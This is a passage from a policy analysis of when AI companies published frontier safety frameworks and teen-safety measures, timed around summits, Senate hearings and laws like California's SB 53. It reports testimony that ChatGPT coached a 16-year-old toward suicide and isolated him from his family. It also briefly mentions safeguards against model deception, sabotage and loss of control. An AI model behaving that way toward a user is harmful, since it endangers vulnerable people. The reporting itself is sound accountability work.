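| Nvidia | Around the deadline | 3 | 16% | No |
| Magic | Before 2025 | 7 | 11% | No |
| Naver | Before 2025 | 5 | 10% | No |
| Cohere | For the deadline | 3 | 8% | No |

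The five companies that published before 2025 average about 22%, and the seven that published around the deadline average about 17%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference, and without them the early group averages 14%. Stelling and colleagues scored later versions of those two companies' policies, which had benefited from revision, so the averages don't show that the deadline made frameworks worse.

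A fairer comparison leaves out the four companies for which METR records revisions. The six unrevised frameworks from around the deadline average 17.5%, against 10.5% for the two unrevised earlier ones, Magic's and Naver's. Two companies are too few to show that the deadline improved frameworks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write G42's framework, so that score needs some caution, but removing it lowers the deadline average only to about 16%. These data do not suggest that frameworks written for the deadline were worse than early ones from comparable companies.

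The version of DeepMind's framework published for the Paris summit was also more precise in some respects than a later revision. Stelling and colleagues compared this version, from the week before the summit, with the one from September 2025, which had no summit near it. The earlier text named the three internal councils responsible for oversight, and one of its thresholds referred to doubling the pace of machine learning research compared with 2020–2024. The later text refers to an "appropriate governance function" and a "substantially accelerating" pace.

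The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company with strong internal procedures and a short document would score badly. The criteria also check whether a practice is present, not whether it would work, so a high score can't show that a threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

### What the deadline achieved

The best evidence that the deadline mattered is the timing of first publications. Between the Seoul summit and the end of January 2025, only Magic and Naver published frameworks for the first time. Seven more companies did so in February and March, and METR's list contained no further newcomers by December. If companies had published whenever they finished, first frameworks would probably have been spread more evenly. All twelve publishers had also signed the commitments, while large developers that had not signed,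 such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, published no frameworks. This is weaker evidence, because companies that were willing to publish may simply have been more willing to sign.

The deadline may only have led some companies to write a framework sooner than they would have had to anyway. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect less than a year later, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice also need one. Meta or Microsoft might well have waited for those rules. But in May 2024 few people could have been confident that either text would turn out as it did, and lawmakers could draw on published frameworks when they wrote the rules.

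Some of the policies published for the deadline also contained ideas that the leading laboratories lacked. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance and set up a board to govern its most advanced AI. Nvidia committed to regular safety drills. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies without frontier models can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises.

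The argument against the deadline is that a company could get credit for having a document whatever it said, and nobody at the summit had the authority to reject a weak one. Microsoft's framework covers all nine of METR's elements but scores only 18%, because a document can have a section on each subject and still leave most decisions open. xAI could submit a draft that did not apply to its current models, and Cohere could concentrate on risks to its business customers. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned that companies might profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them.

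Later events support part of this criticism. By December 2025, all three companies with frameworks from before Seoul had revised them, but only xAI had done so among the seven that published around the deadline. A company that used its framework to make decisions would probably find something to correct within ten months, so the lack of revisions suggests that several companies wrote theirs mainly to fulfil the promise. Alternatively, companies with less capable models may have had little occasion to apply their rules.

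On balance, the deadline probably did more good than harm. Weak frameworks gave outsiders a text to compare with later versions, which let Stelling and colleagues document xAI's changes, and there is little sign that the rush lowered quality. The main fault was that the commitments set a date but no review process. For the argument about timing, the February frameworks, like the replies before Bletchley, should count as the result of a single agreement.

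### The New Delhi summit of February 2026

The next summit, which India had scheduled for 19 and 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, is a useful comparison because it had an audience but no comparable deadline. The Seoul commitments refer only to the summit in France and set no later date for new or revised frameworks.

The February 2026 summit did not prompt a group of companies to publish their first frameworks either. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. Stelling and colleagues, who updated their text after Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, still list those twelve. Few companies revised their frameworks around the summit. Anthropic released the third version of its policy on 24 February, a few days after the summit. DeepMind's nearest revisions came in September 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI did not revise its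 Preparedness Framework between April 2025 and the summit. xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with Californian law (xAI, 2025), and its next version is effective from 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework due under the Seoul commitments | Yes | No |
| First frameworks in the week before or on opening day | 6, including xAI's draft | None known |
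| Known revisions within two weeks | Google DeepMind's | Anthropic's |

This suggests that the agreed deadline caused the Paris cluster, and that the presence of ministers and journalists alone would not have produced it. The comparison has weaknesses. By 2026 most companies willing to publish had already done so. The Californian law had taken effect seven weeks before the New Delhi summit, which gave companies that needed to update their frameworks a reason to do so in December. The comparison also covers only frameworks, and a company that wants attention at a summit can get it with less work from a blog post or a pledge.

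### The companies without a framework

Six signatories had published nothing when METR and Stelling and colleagues compiled their lists: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In June 2026, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues reported in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty signatories had not honoured the promise. The two additional companies are presumably IBM and Samsung. The count of eight relies on METR's data from December 2025, so it would miss any framework published in the first half of 2026.

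The six include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The difficulty of writing a framework is not a convincing excuse, because METR offers example drafts, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. Two other explanations are possible, though neither fulfils the promise to publish. Some of the six may believe that their models fall outside the commitments' definition of frontier AI. Others may have a framework that the public cannot see, because the EU's code requires companies to give theirs to the European AI Office.

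The six have faced few consequences for their silence other than bad grades from nonprofits. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Mistral a failing grade in its AI Safety Index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI also failed, although it had published three versions of its framework since the draft.

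## Safety announcements just before hearings and votes

The Paris summit came with an agreed deadline for publishing, but a legislative hearing doesn't require a company to publish anything. If a company makes a safety announcement on the morning of a hearing, no outside deadline explains the date.

The best-documented example is OpenAI's announcement about teenage ChatGPT users on 16 September 2025, hours before a US Senate hearing on the harm of AI chatbots. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from a bereaved family and promised features that parents could soon try. Conclusions from this child safety case may not carry over to frameworks for catastrophic risk, which consist mainly of promises about situations that may never arise.

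### From the lawsuit to the hearing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had coached Adam towards suicide. His father, Matthew Raine, also told senators in his *Written Testimony* (2025) that the chatbot had drawn Adam away from his family.

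On the day the parents sued, as Quartz reported, OpenAI announced improvements in how ChatGPT recognises distress. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company conceded that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations and promised parental controls "soon". OpenAI said it had planned to write more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to publish earlier. This is an unusually direct admission by the company that outside events changed when it published, although it did not mention the lawsuit.

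A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised the parental controls within a month and previewed its plans for the next 120 days. California's attorney general opened an investigation in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI announces special ChatGPT for teenagers ahead of Senate hearing*. In the week before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into OpenAI and five other companies, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*.

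Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, called the hearing after reports that young people had died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025). It is unclear exactly when he called it. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* previewed the hearing on 15 September, and Senate rules normally require a week's public notice, so the hearing date was probably public by 9 September. OpenAI had published both of its earlier posts by then. It very likely promised parental controls before Hawley called the hearing and probably set the one-month deadline before then too, though companies sometimes hear about hearings before the public does.

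On the morning of 16 September, OpenAI published two more posts. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) discussed conflicts between those three aims, and *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) set out the new plans. Raine and two mothers testified that afternoon. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing, Hawley remarked that Altman's piece "just coincidentally came out this morning".

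### What was new, and what OpenAI delivered

OpenAI acknowledged that it had already announced most of the parental controls. The main new plan was age prediction, in which software would estimate whether a user is under 18 and move likely minors to a restricted version of ChatGPT. If unsure, OpenAI would treat the user as a minor, but adults would have a way to prove their age. OpenAI also added "blackout hours", when teenagers could not use the chatbot.

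Another change reversed a policy. In August OpenAI had written that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. Three weeks later, it said it might do so if a teenager was in acute distress and it could not reach a parent. Altman also promised that ChatGPT would no longer flirt or discuss suicide with teenagers, according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT won't talk to teens about suicide any more*.

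| Promise | First announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, including linked accounts | 26 August 2025, with details on 2 September | Launched on 29 September 2025 |
| Alerts to parents about acute distress | 2 September 2025 | Launched on 29 September 2025 |
| Blackout hours | 16 September 2025 | Launched on 29 September 2025 as "quiet hours" |
| Contacting police if no parent responds | 16 September 2025 | OpenAI was still working out the process on 29 September |
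| Age prediction, with a restricted version for likely minors | 16 September 2025 | Rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow |
| A trusted emergency contact for teenagers | 26 August 2025, as an idea under consideration | In February 2026 OpenAI said a version for adults was coming soon |

OpenAI launched the parental controls by its deadline and described them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The launch came 13 days after the hearing and on the day California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, but the deadline OpenAI had set on 2 September is enough to explain the date. OpenAI had promised that parents would be able to switch off both memory and chat history, but its launch announcement lists a switch only for memory.

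The controls also had weaknesses. Teenagers could turn them off, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted, although OpenAI would tell the parents if a teenager unlinked an account. In October, Raine called the safeguards limited in written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), and cited a Washington Post columnist who had bypassed them within minutes. The Family Online Safety Institute tested the controls in November with a simulated teenage account. It found problems with age checks, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

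Age prediction took longer, with OpenAI beginning the rollout 126 days after announcing the plan, though it had not promised a date. OpenAI explained in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that the system uses signals such as account age, the times of day when someone is active and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly classified as minors can confirm their age with a selfie.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build this system. Babu (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* that the company planned an "adult mode" for the first quarter of 2026, after Altman spoke of allowing mature content for users who verified their age. To offer such content, OpenAI would need some way to keep children out. The Senate hearing may have influenced when OpenAI announced age prediction, but it would probably have wanted the technology anyway.

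OpenAI released *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) on 18 August 2026, eleven months after the hearing. It adds homework help and further protections to the existing restrictions. For example, the chatbot should not imply that it has feelings or is conscious. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Ann O'Leary as saying that the product should be safe even for families that don't use the parental controls. That is closer to what Raine asked for at the hearing, where he called parental controls "the very, very minimum".

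### A common tactic or a response to pressure

Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, told O'Brien that making a "big, splashy announcement right on the eve of a hearing" was a fairly common tactic that Meta used all the time. In a Fairplay statement the same day, he called the announcement a cynical attempt to undermine the hearing and stall regulation (Fairplay, 2025).

Golin accuses OpenAI of choosing the date because of the hearing, and of doing so to weaken the case for regulation. The circumstances support the first claim fairly well. OpenAI must have known about the hearing, which was on the same subject as the announcement. It could have waited 13 days and announced age prediction and blackout hours when it launched the parental controls. It also stood to gain from the timing, because senators were about to hear that the company had done too little.

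OpenAI probably timed the September announcement to the hearing. It had already admitted to bringing forward its August post, which shows it was willing to adjust its publication dates to outside events. Coincidence is still possible, because OpenAI was publishing on this subject often. Between 26 August and 29 September, it announced teen safety measures on four of about 24 working days. If it had picked those days at random, the chance that one of them fell on the day of the hearing would have been about one in six.

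The claim about OpenAI's purpose has less support. A company could publish on the same morning either to stall regulation or to show parents it is fixing a problem. Golin offered no evidence about OpenAI's intentions, and his claim that the tactic is common rests on his experience with Meta.

Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on youth safety and previously led youth policy at Meta, gave a more favourable assessment. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, published by Tech Policy Press, J (2025) agreed that lawsuits and bad headlines had forced OpenAI to act, but praised it for being candid about the conflict between safety and privacy and for promising to put safety first. She took Altman's authorship of one of the posts as a sign that the subject had become a priority at the top of the company. Her consulting work gives her a professional interest in encouraging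 such efforts, but she also questioned OpenAI's plans, asking, for instance, how accurate age prediction must be when a mistake could expose a 13-year-old to the adult version.

J and Golin agree that OpenAI acted under pressure but disagree, mainly about how much its promises were worth. OpenAI's later record gives J some support. The company launched the features it had set a date for, and later most of the others. It also partly addressed two of Golin's complaints, that the announcement did not mention limits on data collection or on ChatGPT's human-like features. The September controls let parents keep their children's conversations out of model training, and the 2026 version restricts human-like behaviour. But these changes don't address his main objection, that OpenAI should not offer ChatGPT to minors until it has shown the product is safe.

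### How an announcement can affect a hearing

When a company makes a safety announcement on the day of a hearing, reporters can cover both. Godoy of Reuters included OpenAI's age prediction plan in an article previewing the hearing, and PC Gamer put Altman's promises and the parents' testimony in the same headline. Readers who would otherwise have heard only the accusations also learned what the company was doing about them.

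The extra coverage doesn't always help the company. O'Brien's article led with the parents and gave OpenAI's new safeguards one paragraph, followed by two paragraphs of Golin's criticism. The Washington Examiner focused on the announcement but mentioned the hearing in the headline, so readers who came for news of a new product also learned that the Senate was investigating chatbots.

An announcement also gives witnesses something to answer, and the later it comes, the less time they have to prepare. In his written testimony, Raine criticised OpenAI's "vague announcements" since the lawsuit and its request for 120 days. He did not discuss age prediction, presumably because he had finished writing before OpenAI announced it. When a senator asked each witness for one change they wanted, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, named robust age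 assurance and a ban on AI companions for minors. OpenAI had already promised a version of age assurance that morning.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's launch announcement quoted Torney, who called the parental controls "a good starting point" but stressed that they were only part of the solution. OpenAI said it had consulted his organisation, so the quotation may simply reflect useful cooperation. Still, a company can benefit from adopting part of what a critic wants, because this gives the critic a reason to say something encouraging in public.

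An announcement can also let lawmakers say that legislation can wait because the industry is acting. Golin feared this effect, but none of the senators at the hearing cited the announcement as a reason for delay. Hawley contrasted OpenAI's promises with messages ChatGPT had sent to Adam Raine and concluded that people could not trust AI companies. Two days later, he demanded documents from OpenAI and four other companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

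The announcement may have had more influence on legislators who did not attend, and OpenAI continued trying to persuade them. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* reported that in November 2025 the company published a blueprint it hoped lawmakers would use when writing safety standards for teenagers. Senators had by then proposed banning chatbots for minors. The blueprint recommended age prediction, parental controls and a default to the under-18 version, all of which OpenAI had already launched or said it was developing. A law based on the blueprint would require little of OpenAI beyond what it had already promised.

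A more favourable explanation is that a hearing can push a company to release work it already has under way, because executives don't want to appear to have done nothing. OpenAI wrote in a post on 2 September, two weeks before the hearing, that it had begun building family features earlier that year. The parental controls it launched in September included an alert system in which trained staff review possible signs of self-harm before contacting parents. OpenAI could hardly have built this in the 13 days after the hearing, so at least part of the announcement described real work.

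Making companies publish such work is useful even when they want good publicity. Once OpenAI had publicly promised the controls, Raine and outside testers could compare the results with the promises. But the hearing was probably only part of the reason OpenAI published its plans. The company was already facing a lawsuit, a state investigation and a federal inquiry, any of which could have led it to publish them. The lawsuit seems to have most influenced what OpenAI promised, while the hearing probably affected when it announced the later additions.

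The two accounts are also compatible. A company can have a genuine plan almost ready and release it on the morning that benefits it most. OpenAI kept most of its promises, which is evidence against an empty gesture but little evidence of why the company chose 16 September.

### The endorsement of the Kids Online Safety Act

On 13 May 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal announced that OpenAI had endorsed their Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would give online platforms a legal duty of care towards children. An earlier version passed the Senate 91 to 3 but stalled in the House of Representatives. Blackburn was due to chair a hearing later that day on jury verdicts against social media companies in California and New Mexico.

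The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) does not identify who chose its release date. It includes a statement from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, so OpenAI at least cooperated with the release. But the senators published it, and they had an obvious reason to do so that day. The day before, they had joined parents at a rally for the bill, where the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee promised to advance it. They also had limited time to pass it, with midterm elections less than six months away.

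The endorsement also helped the senators' argument. Blumenthal used it to suggest that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his lobbyists were increasingly the bill's only opponents. OpenAI had less to gain from announcing it that day, because the hearing was mainly about social media rather than OpenAI's products. The senators therefore probably chose the date, though OpenAI may have agreed to it or even suggested it.

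Golin's charge of stalling does not fit this case well either, since OpenAI was supporting a bill that the senators wanted to pass. OpenAI may have wanted goodwill in Congress, or it may have expected the bill to burden social media companies more than itself. Either motive would be positioning, but not an attempt to weaken the effect of a hearing. The endorsement also does not meet the definition of a safety publication, because OpenAI took a position on a law and did not say how it would handle risks from its own models.

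### Two sequences from 2024

Two earlier sequences are closer to the subject of catastrophic risk, but they offer weaker evidence of deliberate timing.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay model releases. The next day, former insiders at AI companies, including former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, testified before a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI had created the safety committee in late May and given it 90 days to make recommendations, after which the company would publish an update. The 90 days ended in late August, so an update in September was unsurprising. That schedule does not explain the exact day, and OpenAI may have wanted to announce the change before its critics testified.

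On 29 August 2024, the day after California's Assembly passed Senate Bill 1047, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The announcement came too late to influence the Assembly's vote, but it could still have affected the governor, who vetoed the bill a month later. The institute was a federal body, so the companies did not control the date alone. Only OpenAI had a clear reason to want the agreements to count against the bill, since it opposed the bill and argued for federal rules. Anthropic had said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

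## Frameworks published because a law set the date

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the companies it covers to have a public safety framework, and the state can fine those that lack one. OpenAI faced no such deadline when it announced its plans for teenagers in September 2025. When a law sets the deadline, the publication date reveals little about a company's motive. Other choices reveal more. Some companies published early, others kept using old documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate framework for the law.

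### What the Californian law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. In between, he convened a working group on how to regulate the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the resulting approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims.

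Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also review it every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish reports about their models but don't need a framework.

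The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law firm Steptoe gives failing to publish or update a framework as an example of a violation. A company can also violate the law by breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count. The maximum fine for a single violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so fines alone are a weak threat unless violations add up.

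Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also says that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold. Anthropic and xAI evidently disagreed, since both published frameworks to comply with it.

### Who published around 1 January 2026

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected and dated the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks. The table shows what xAI and the five companies named by Brookings had in place when the law took effect.

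| Company | Newest framework on 1 January 2026 | Next framework or revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | 2 March 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier AI framework, 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 22 September 2025 | 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
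| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 8 February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 3 February 2025 | 7 April 2026 |

All six companies had a public framework on the date the law set, but only Anthropic and xAI had issued a new one in the preceding weeks. The other four had documents from before Newsom signed the bill. These may have satisfied the law, which lets companies choose most of their own rules, but no court or regulator is known to have ruled on them.

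Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks within four months. The clearest sign that a law influenced any of them is in Microsoft's change log, where the company writes that it adjusted its update schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements every six months, but Zhu found that it now promises to do so at least every twelve. Here a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice.

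### What OpenAI relied on until May

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, 147 days after California's law took effect. Until then it apparently relied on its Preparedness Framework, although it does not seem to have publicly designated that document as the framework the law requires.

The best evidence comes from a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as the first model with "high" hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then alleged that this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had broken the law by not putting them in place.

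*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently over long periods. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. OpenAI is not reported to have argued that a different document was its legal framework, though that would have been the simplest defence if it were true.

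If the Preparedness Framework satisfied the law, OpenAI was on time and chose the 28 May date itself; otherwise it was almost five months late. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

European enforcement explains the delay better than the difficulty of drafting does, because METR (2025) had offered an example framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, since at least August 2025. Enforcement was due to begin roughly ten weeks after OpenAI published, according to *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026). Federal politics may also have played a part, since a company that wants to extend California's rules nationwide has a reason to show first that it follows them. On 2 June OpenAI proposed national rules that would build on state laws such as California's, in the same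 week that Altman met congressional leaders, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted.

### The legal document and the voluntary one

Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use its new framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI made a similar distinction in May, keeping the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach.

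The fines for breaking a framework most likely apply only to the framework the law requires. If so, a company can loosen its voluntary policy without having to justify the change to the state, as Anthropic could when it revised its scaling policy in February 2026. Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments, but that protection probably covers only commitments in the legally required framework.

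Having two separate documents would make it harder to bring a complaint like the one in February against OpenAI. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but leaves out the specific rule about high hacking ability that the Midas Project had relied on. OpenAI also wanted a public summary for European purposes, and Anthropic had separated its documents before any such dispute, although a critic could suspect that OpenAI wrote the second document to make complaints harder.

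In September the Midas Project made a new complaint, this time based on the legal document. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, its preview and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in its May framework. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

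OpenAI's wording leaves it some discretion. It promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish details of its assessments, but it did not explicitly promise to publish each model's tier. It also called most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. But the law is meant to let outsiders check whether a company follows its own rules, and they cannot do that for loss of control if OpenAI does not publish how it rated its models.

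The legal documents are broader than the voluntary ones in some respects. Anthropic's compliance framework assesses the risks of cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats and harmful manipulation, while its scaling policy sets no thresholds for them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its legal framework includes harmful manipulation, without setting tiers for it.

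The legally required documents can also change when the voluntary ones do. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times between March and July 2026, and in its change log it attributes parts of the June and July revisions to updates of its scaling policy. The July revision came 16 days after the corresponding policy update. The law allows such changes but requires Anthropic to explain them.

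### One commitment in both documents

Anthropic's promise of security audits shows how a commitment can change when it moves from a voluntary document to a legal one. Zhu quotes the passage from the May 2025 scaling policy and its closest counterpart in the July 2026 version of the compliance framework. Anthropic dropped the original passage from the scaling policy in February 2026.

| | Scaling policy, May 2025 | Compliance framework, July 2026 |
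|---|---|---|
| Form of the promise | Anthropic will "develop plans" for audits and "expects" them to include certain steps | Anthropic describes testing and review as existing practice |
| Independent review | Validation of threat models and risk assessments, and an audit of a sample of controls | Independent review of controls, with no method given |
| Simulated attacks | Periodic, broad tests by renowned independent experts | Penetration testing, with no requirements for the testers |
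| Reporting | Findings go to management | Not in the corresponding passage |
| State can fine a breach | Probably not | Probably yes |

The later promise is easier to enforce, but it is also harder to break, because almost any regular testing with some independent review would satisfy it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have departed from its plan if it stopped auditing samples of its controls. That policy was not very firm either, since Anthropic promised only to develop plans.

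Zhu found that Anthropic never told readers about the move. Anthropic has also removed the first three versions of the compliance framework from the portal where it published them, so readers cannot check there whether the December 2025 text was more specific.

### The EU code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Providers of the riskiest models can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must give the European AI Office a safety and security framework and send the office each update within five business days. They must also reassess the framework at least once a year and record how and why it changed.

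The public may never see the full document. OpenAI has published only a summary of its European framework, so a count of public documents would miss the original and the date OpenAI submitted it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's and New York's laws also involve private reporting.

Several companies published or revised frameworks in the ten weeks before European enforcement began. OpenAI published its legal framework on 28 May, Anthropic revised its compliance framework on 8 June and 24 July, and xAI revised its framework on 30 June. Anthropic's change log attributes its two revisions mainly to its view of the threats and to changes in its scaling policy, so they may be unrelated to the European date. xAI's text shows more European influence. The revision replaced the 50% limit on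 a model's dishonesty rate with a general criterion for accepting "systemic" risk, a term from the AI Act.

xAI also appears to have published no explanation of its revision. Zhu counted 44 material changes to its commitments, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated one. If California regards these as a material modification of the framework, xAI owed the public a justification by the end of July. The act does not define that term.

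New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's law and a newer one in Illinois, all of which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. No framework published by early December 2026 is known to have been a response to the RAISE Act. Large developers that already have a Californian framework may be able to use it in New York with few changes, so publishing nothing new in December would not show that they were ignoring the law.

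### Legal and agreed deadlines compared

Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had published a finished framework by the Paris summit. That count includes Cohere, whose framework Zhu dates to 11 February 2025, the summit's second day. All six companies in the table above had a published framework when California's law took effect.

This difference is poor evidence that fines work better than promises. All six had published finished frameworks before the law existed, and the signatories that had published nothing were mostly smaller or foreign companies that the law may not cover. No company is known to have published its first framework because of SB 53.

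The legal documents cover some subjects more systematically. For example, OpenAI sets out how it handles safety incidents, which subsidiary is responsible for compliance in each region, and how it will publish changes. But the law requires companies to address a subject without specifying how much they must promise, and OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

Revisions have not become noticeably more transparent since the law took effect. Zhu compared changes to companies' commitments with the companies' explanations of them. The explanations did not fully identify 60% of the material changes in three revisions from before 2026, and 67% in five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that transparency got worse, and language models did much of the coding without an independent human check. Some of the later revisions were also to voluntary documents, which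 the duty to justify changes may not cover.

Companies that missed the Seoul deadline mostly faced bad publicity. In California, a company that publishes late also risks a fine, but neither of the Midas Project's complaints is known to have led to one. The threat may still matter to a company's lawyers. Anthropic and xAI both met California's deadline, although xAI had missed its own 2025 deadline for a finished framework.

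Anthropic published its framework on 19 December, 13 days early, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major company to do so. The timing is only weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because 19 December was the last Friday before Christmas, a bad day to seek attention and a natural one to finish work before the holidays. The text of the announcement is better evidence. Anthropic used it to remind readers that it had endorsed the law and to ask Congress for a national version, so it was openly using a compliance document to influence policy.

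In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that signed the EU code as compliant with the state's own rules. By August 2026 it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No deadline required OpenAI to ask for this change, which would put new duties on it as well as its rivals. It may have asked because it was alarmed by Astra and the Hugging Face breach, or because it wanted to look strict after them. Publishing the risk tiers for its own models would make the first explanation more convincing, and the existing law already gives OpenAI a reason to do so.

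## Anthropic's revised scaling policy of 24 February 2026

Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on Tuesday 24 February 2026. It chose the date itself, because the policy is voluntary, unlike the compliance framework it wrote for California. The revision withdrew a reassuring promise, whereas critics usually suspect companies of timing the release of such promises. On the same day, the US defence secretary threatened to punish Anthropic for restricting military use of its models, and journalists soon asked whether the two events were connected.

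### What version 3.0 removed and added

Like other frameworks, the earlier versions consisted mainly of conditional promises. Anthropic said it would pause training and deployment if a model reached the threshold for a dangerous capability before the safeguards for it were ready.

The promise had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

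| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless a competitor was going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
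| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Risk assessment | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | A report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert input on assessments | Published external review, required in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic gave up its general promise to stop if stronger safeguards were not ready in time. It did not lower any existing safeguard, and it still promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters that block dangerous requests.

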